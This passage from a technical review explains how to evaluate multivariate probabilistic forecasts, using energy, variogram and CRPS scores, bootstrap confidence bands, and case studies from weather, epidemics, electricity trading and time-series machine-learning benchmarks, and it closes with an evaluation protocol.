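The score differences are often correlated over time, especially when forecast periods overlap. If the companies issue joint forecasts for the next three days every morning, consecutive forecasts share two days, and one surprising day affects three scores. The standard error then has to include the autocovariances $\gamma_k$, the covariances between differences that are $k$ cases apart:

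$$\mathrm{SE}(\bar\Delta)=\sqrt{\frac{\gamma_0+2\sum_{k\ge1}\gamma_k}{n}} .$$

The numerator is called the long-run variance. If the differences have a correlation of 0.5 one day apart, 0.2 two days apart and zero beyond that, the long-run variance is 2.4 times the ordinary variance. In the example, this raises the standard error from 0.2 to 0.31, lowers the test statistic to 0.97, and raises the number of days needed to about 840. The formula in Ziel and Berk's paper omits the autocovariances, so it suits their independent simulated cases but not overlapping forecasts.

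The test also assumes that the expected difference and the autocovariances stay the same over time. If one company does better in summer and the other in winter, the average difference depends on which months the data include. In that case, a plot of the differences over time is more informative than the test.

### Ensembles of different sizes

The plain energy score penalizes small ensembles, no matter how many cases are scored. In the running example, a perfect forecaster with 30 members scores 0.871 on average, while a forecaster who ignores the correlation but supplies many thousands of members gets a better score of 0.868. More cases would make this wrong ranking look more certain, so comparing the underlying models requires equal ensemble sizes or the fair estimate.

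The fair estimate removes the average penalty for a small ensemble but not the random error. Marcotte and colleagues used fair estimates of the energy score and still found little power with small ensembles. A non-significant result with 20 members may therefore be weak evidence about forecast quality. If members take little computation to simulate, adding more is usually easier than waiting for more observations.

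### Many horizons, variables and forecasters

Most evaluations involve more than one comparison. If two forecasters are equally good and an evaluator runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant. Reporting only the significant tests would be misleading. Ordinary confidence intervals have the same problem, because the coverage level of each applies to that interval alone.

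Pohle and colleagues therefore construct bands that contain all the true values at once with a chosen probability. The bands can cover several horizons, variables and forecasting methods, and they apply to skill scores as well as to average scores and their differences. The calculation has four steps:

1. Compute every score for every case, and from these the skill scores.
2. Draw blocks of consecutive cases at random, with replacement, and join them into an artificial dataset of the original length. Keep all scores from the same case together.
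3. Recompute the skill scores for many such datasets and take the standard deviation of each one.
4. Extend the band on both sides of each skill score by a common multiple of its standard deviation.

Drawing blocks preserves correlation over time, and keeping each case's scores together preserves correlation between horizons and variables. Pohle and colleagues suggest using a block length of about $3n^{1/4}$, which is 9 for 100 cases, and checking a few other lengths.

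The simplest way to choose the multiple is the Bonferroni correction, as for a prediction box. It raises the multiple from 1.645 for a single 90% interval to 2.50 for a 90% band over eight horizons. A more precise method, as for a simultaneous prediction band, finds the largest standardised deviation in each artificial dataset and takes the 90% quantile of these values. This gives narrower bands when the skill scores are strongly correlated.

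In simulations by Pohle and colleagues, ordinary intervals covered all the true skill scores much too rarely, while both kinds of band covered them all close to 90% of the time when the cases were independent. Strong correlation over time made the bands too narrow, because the resampling then underestimates the variance. This affected the Bonferroni bands less, so they are the ones Pohle and colleagues recommend for time series. With 400 scores per case, 400 cases and strong correlation over time, their coverage was still about 80%, but with 100 cases it was considerably lower.

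In one comparison of macroeconomic models over 116 quarters, the model with time-varying parameters was 6.2% better by the energy score across all eight horizons combined. The 90% interval, from −2.3% to 14.7%, included zero, so the overall advantage was not significant. At a horizon of one quarter, the advantage was about 15%, with a band from 5.6% to 23.8%, and the improvement was significant at horizons of up to three quarters. Allowing for correlation over time roughly doubled the width of the ordinary intervals, and correcting for the eight horizons widened them further.

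To compare two forecasters, the evaluator should compute an interval for the difference between their average scores, or for the skill of one relative to the other. Separate intervals for each forecaster's average score can overlap even when the paired difference is clearly significant, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to conclude from an overlap that the forecasters do not differ.

Using several scores also means making several comparisons. An evaluator who computes the energy score, three versions of the variogram score and 24 hourly CRPS values has 28 chances to find a difference. Choosing one main score in advance avoids most of this problem, and the other scores can then help explain the result.

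## Choosing measures for a purpose: weather, epidemics, electricity and machine-learning benchmarks

The main score should suit the decision the forecast serves. A harbour master deciding whether to close one flood gate needs only the distribution of the sea level at that gate, so the CRPS is enough. A relief agency estimating how many harbours could flood in the same week needs the joint distribution across harbours. Forecasters in the four fields below use different measures, and in each field the usual ones miss something that some users need.

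### Weather: sea levels and mountain stations

Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, trained a diffusion model, an AI model that turns random noise into samples step by step, to forecast weekly sea levels at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast 2 to 12 weeks ahead. Each forecast had 500 members. The reference forecast consisted of past sea levels from the same time of year. Over 184 test dates, the model's CRPS was better than the reference's at every lead time. Its energy score was better at 2 and 4 weeks and not significantly different at 8 and 12, but its variogram score was worse at every lead time.

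To see how much each score responds to dependence, Howard and Barnes shuffled the 500 values at each gauge separately. A shuffled member might combine Boston's value from member 12 with Key West's from member 340. Each gauge keeps the same 500 values, so the CRPS does not change, but the dependence between gauges disappears. They did the same to the reference forecast and compared the scores before and after.

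Shuffling the model's members barely changed the energy score, and the change was only slightly larger than for the reference. The variogram score became much worse, and it worsened considerably more for the model than for the reference. The small change in the energy score was still statistically significant, so the energy score was sensitive to the dependence.

Howard and Barnes conclude that the model's joint structure is worse than that of random historical draws. Their shuffling test suggests that this only partly explains the model's poor variogram score. Shuffling worsened the model's score more than the reference's, so the model is even further behind when neither forecast has any dependence. Errors in its marginal distributions, such as different biases at neighbouring gauges, may therefore explain some of the poor score. The largest deficit was between Atlantic City and the Battery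 in New York, whose sea levels have a correlation of 0.98. Howard and Barnes suspect that the model makes this correlation too strong. But the two levels rarely differ much, so even a small bias in their difference would worsen the score considerably. A cleaner test would keep the model's values at each gauge and rearrange them in the rank order of past observations. If the variogram score improved, the model's dependence would be at fault.

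They also tested whether more training data would help, using the Lorenz-96 equations, a simplified model of the atmosphere with 40 variables. Even with the equivalent of 170 years of data, skill on the variogram score stayed below skill on the CRPS for forecasts 5 and 10 days ahead. A perfect forecast can show the same gap, although they see it as a structural flaw in learned models. If two outcomes are independent and normal, and a perfect forecast explains half of each one's variance, its skill relative to the long-run distribution is 29% by the CRPS and 18% by the variogram score with $p=0.5$. If a fifth of the variance is predictable, the figures are 11% and 3%.

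A comparison with a physics-based ensemble is more informative. When the physics-based and diffusion ensembles had the same average spread, variogram skill was 91% of CRPS skill for the physics-based ensemble and 75% for the diffusion ensemble. The physics-based ensemble had the advantage of using the exact equations that generated the data. These results don't explain the negative variogram skill for sea levels, because a perfect forecast can't have negative expected skill.

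Forecasts for 122 stations in the French Alps provide an example of dependence over time. Landry and colleagues compared their model, trained on the energy score of each station's 42-hour sequence, with a version trained on the CRPS of each hour separately.

| Measure on test data | Trained on energy score | Trained on CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS, temperature | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| CRPS, precipitation | 0.10 | 0.10 |
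| Energy score across stations, precipitation | 2.81 | 2.92 |
| Variogram score of nearby stations, wind | 2.33 | 2.47 |
| Variogram score of nearby stations, precipitation | 2.03 | 2.07 |

The scores are close, but the members look very different. In a precipitation forecast for Zermatt, the members of the CRPS-trained version were smooth curves stacked in order, more like quantiles than possible sequences of weather. A frequency analysis confirmed that the forecasts varied too little from hour to hour. Training on the energy score reduced this problem, but some of it remained, especially for wind and precipitation.

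The joint scores in the table compare stations at the same hour, so they don't test the sequence of hours. Someone who feeds each member into a river model needs realistic sequences, because ten hours of light rain and one hour of violent rain can have very different effects. A variogram score across hours, or the CRPS of the heaviest hour, would test this directly.

### Epidemics: quantiles and variant shares

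The COVID-19 Forecast Hub scored its quantiles for each place and week with the weighted interval score. This suits a hospital that plans its beds for a particular week, but not one that needs the total for a month. If the forecasts for four weeks each have a standard deviation of 100 admissions, the standard deviation of the total is 200 if the weeks are independent and 400 if they are perfectly correlated. The weekly quantiles can be the same in both cases, and then the weighted interval score is the same too. The quantiles also don't determine the distribution of the peak week.

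In the US SARS-CoV-2 Variant Nowcast Hub, launched in 2024, teams estimate the shares of up to ten virus variants in each state every week, for the past month and the next ten days. The shares must sum to one, so when one variant's share rises, others must fall. Separate quantiles for each variant would not enforce this constraint, and the medians might not sum to one. The hub therefore uses the energy score to evaluate samples of all the shares jointly, and the Brier score, a squared-error score for probabilities, to evaluate the mean forecast.

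In *Comparison of probabilistic nowcasts and forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant proportions*, MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues (2026) used these scores to compare 12 models with a baseline that assumes the same variant shares in every state. They produced forecasts for 106 past weeks. The table shows four of the 13 models.

| Model | Mean energy score | Median energy score | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
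| Cubic trends, correlated variants, extra variation in counts | 1.998 | 1.205 | 0.264 |
| Linear trends, equal variances, extra variation in counts | 2.194 | 1.210 | 0.261 |
| Cubic trends, equal variances | 3.046 | 1.314 | 0.275 |
| Baseline | 2.739 | 1.257 | 0.268 |

The most complex model reduced the mean energy score by 27% relative to the baseline but the median by only 4%. A simpler model had the best Brier score, which does not account for uncertainty.

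The paper's formula for the energy score defines the norm as the sum of squared elements, without the square root, so the score would assess only the forecast mean. The results suggest that this is a misprint and that the calculations used the ordinary distance. In a forecast for Georgia, two models had similar means, but the one with wider intervals and better coverage had the better energy score. With squared distances, their scores would have been nearly equal.

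MacArthur and colleagues computed the energy score on counts, not shares. They simulated how many samples of each variant laboratories would find, given the total number eventually sequenced in each state on each day. This accounts for sampling noise, which makes the observed share very uncertain when a state sequenced only five samples. However, it also gives more weight to days with many samples. If a forecast share is 5 percentage points too high, the error is one sample out of 20 but 50 out of 1,000. Laboratories sequenced about 2,900 samples a day nationwide in 2022 and about 265 in 2024, so 2022 and the large states influence the mean score most. MacArthur and colleagues attribute the gap between mean and median scores to a few very difficult cases, but differences in sample size probably contribute. Dividing each score by the number of samples would put it on the scale of shares, but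 would give days with few samples as much weight as days with many.

The score also treats each state and day separately, so it doesn't test forecasts of when a new variant will become dominant or whether it will do so in several states at once.

### Electricity: do better scores earn more?

A battery operator's profit depends on the differences between hourly prices. Hirsch and Ziel used seven forecasting models to plan the daily trades of a 10-megawatt-hour battery on the German market over five years.

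When trades were chosen to maximize expected profit, the models with the best scores also earned the most. This gives little information about the joint forecasts, because a trade's expected profit depends only on expected prices. Two forecasts with the same marginal distributions therefore lead to the same trades, even if their dependence differs.

Because dependence matters to a cautious operator, Hirsch and Ziel also chose trades that maximised the average profit over the worst 10%, 25% or 50% of forecast scenarios. In the 10% and 25% cases, a model that combined a standard price regression with randomly drawn past errors earned the most in total, although its scores were clearly worse than the best model's. The most profitable model had the best or nearly the best energy and variogram scores only in the 50% case, so better joint scores did not reliably mean more profit.

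This seems to be because the worse model underestimated risk. Each model also implies a lower limit that the day's profit should fall below on only 10% of days. The last column shows how often profits fell below that limit when the operator planned for the worst 10% of scenarios, with a battery that charges in one hour and makes one cycle per day.

| Model | Energy score | Variogram score | Days below the 10% limit |
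|---|---|---|---|
| Past prices | 291.1 | 9.07 | 7% |
| Regression with past errors | 79.2 | 3.02 | 32% |
| Full distribution, independent hours | 65.0 | 3.27 | 24% |
| Full distribution, dependent hours | 62.7 | 2.60 | 19% |

An operator who relied on the second model took far more risk than intended, and in these years the extra risk increased profit. Comparing the models by total profit therefore favours the second model, although the operator had asked for caution. Hirsch and Ziel conclude that total profit is not a suitable way to compare forecasts for risk-averse users. They also used each model to forecast the risk of trades chosen with the other models. The full-distribution models did best, including on trades chosen with the more profitable model.

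The profit ranking also depends on the battery. A battery that charges in one hour only has to buy in the cheapest hour and sell in the best later hour, so a forecast that identifies both hours earns the maximum profit even if its prices for all the other hours are wrong. The same forecast could do badly with a four-hour battery, which has to trade in more hours.

Some earlier studies used a trading rule that forecasters can exploit. The trader offers to buy at an upper quantile of the price forecast for the cheap hour and to sell at a lower quantile for the expensive hour, and the trade takes place only if the market accepts both offers. Suppose the prices are independent and normal with means of 50 and 100 euros and a standard deviation of 10 euros each, and the trader uses the 75% and 25% quantiles. Ignoring energy losses, a correct forecast leads to a trade on 56% of days and an expected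 daily profit of 32.9 euros per megawatt-hour of capacity. If the forecast doubles the correct standard deviation, these figures rise to 83% and 44.5 euros. The trader earns 35% more with the wrong forecast because almost every trade is profitable here and the wider forecast prevents fewer of them. Simulations by Hirsch and Ziel show the same effect when the price gap is large and volatility is low.

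### Machine learning: from nine quantiles to whole paths

Machine-learning researchers now train general forecasting models on large collections of time series and compare them on public benchmarks. One benchmark, fev-bench, has 100 tasks and uses a scaled pinball loss to score nine quantiles of each future value, from 10% to 90%. This suits a shop that orders stock for one day at a time. However, fev-bench doesn't test the far tails, which matter to a shop that wants to run out on only 1% of days, or the dependence between days, which matters to a shop that has to order for a whole week.

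Earlier work on joint forecasts often reported CRPS-Sum, the CRPS of the total over all series at each time step. This score can be very sensitive to dependence between the series. *FaCoDiff* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a version that standardises each series first. Adding learned correlations to its model for 137 solar power series reduced the CRPS of the total by 22%, the variogram score by 13% and the energy score by 5%.

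The main objection to CRPS-Sum is that errors can cancel in the total. Suppose 100 series are independent and standard normal, so their total has a standard deviation of 10. A forecaster predicts that 99 series will be exactly zero and that the last is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10. All 100 marginal distributions are wrong, but the forecast of the total is correct, so it has the best possible expected CRPS-Sum. Without standardisation, the largest series also dominate the total. CRPS-Sum is a good measure for someone who needs only the total, but it can't serve as the main score for a joint forecast.

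Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PathFM*, introduced a benchmark for whole paths, along with a model that generates them. It uses 94 of the fev-bench tasks and six measures:

- the energy score of the path
- the energy score of its starting value and step-by-step changes
- the variogram score across time steps
- the CRPS of the total
- the CRPS of the maximum
- the CRPS of the time when the series first exceeds its recent maximum.

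The last three match common decisions about cumulative demand, peak load and the timing of an event. The benchmark combines all six into one skill score relative to a simple seasonal forecast, which scores 0.

Many leading models report only quantiles, so the evaluator has to add the dependence before scoring them. How the evaluator does this can matter more than the differences between models. Google's TimesFM-3 scored 0.492 when Yao and colleagues treated the time steps as independent, and 0.545 when they estimated the correlation between neighbouring steps from past data and extended the tails beyond the reported quantiles. PathFM scored 0.546, which is not significantly better. The way paths are drawn also matters. These results used 32 paths spread evenly over the possible random inputs. With 32 ordinary random draws, TimesFM-3 was slightly ahead, again not significantly. The same team,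 mostly at Amazon, built both PathFM and the benchmark, so independent results would be useful.

A test with fixed marginals gives clearer evidence that PathFM has learned useful dependence. As in the sea-level study, Yao and colleagues kept every forecast value and changed only how they combined the values into paths. PathFM's own paths scored 0.552, compared with 0.532 for paths with a correlation estimated from past data and 0.467 for paths with independent steps. Both differences were statistically significant.

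The path benchmark's main score is calculated for one series at a time, so it doesn't test dependence between series. Yao and colleagues report a separate variogram score for that. Li and colleagues instead compute their energy and variogram scores across all series at one time step, so neither score can penalise their model for generating each future step independently given the past. Their model had the lowest variogram score on eight of nine datasets, but some of the test sets were very small, with 12 forecast windows for taxi demand and five for influenza-like illness.

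### An evaluation protocol

These cases suggest an order of work for someone who has to evaluate joint forecasts.

1. State the decision and the quantity it depends on, such as the total rain over six hours or the price difference between two hours. This determines which outcomes need a joint forecast, and whether the dependence that matters is across places, times or variables.
2. Fix the units, scales and weights before seeing the results, and use the same ones for every forecaster. For shares or rates, decide whether to score them directly or as counts.
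3. Check each outcome's marginal distribution with a histogram and the CRPS, and correct any bias or wrong spread if possible.
4. Choose one strictly proper score for the joint distribution as the main score. This will usually be the logarithmic score for densities and the energy score for ensembles. Use equal ensemble sizes or the fair estimate.
5. Add a score for dependence or for the decision, such as the variogram score or the CRPS of the quantity from step 1. To isolate dependence, shuffle or reorder the members while keeping the marginal distributions fixed. Hirsch and Ziel recommend reporting profit as an additional layer of evidence, alongside proper scores and checks on the decision itself.
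6. Report a prediction region only if someone will use it, for instance a planner who needs an ellipsoid for robust optimisation. Give its nominal level, coverage and size, and a proper score if one exists for that kind of region.
7. Give a confidence interval for each score difference that allows for correlation over time and for the number of comparisons, and state how many cases and members the evaluation used.
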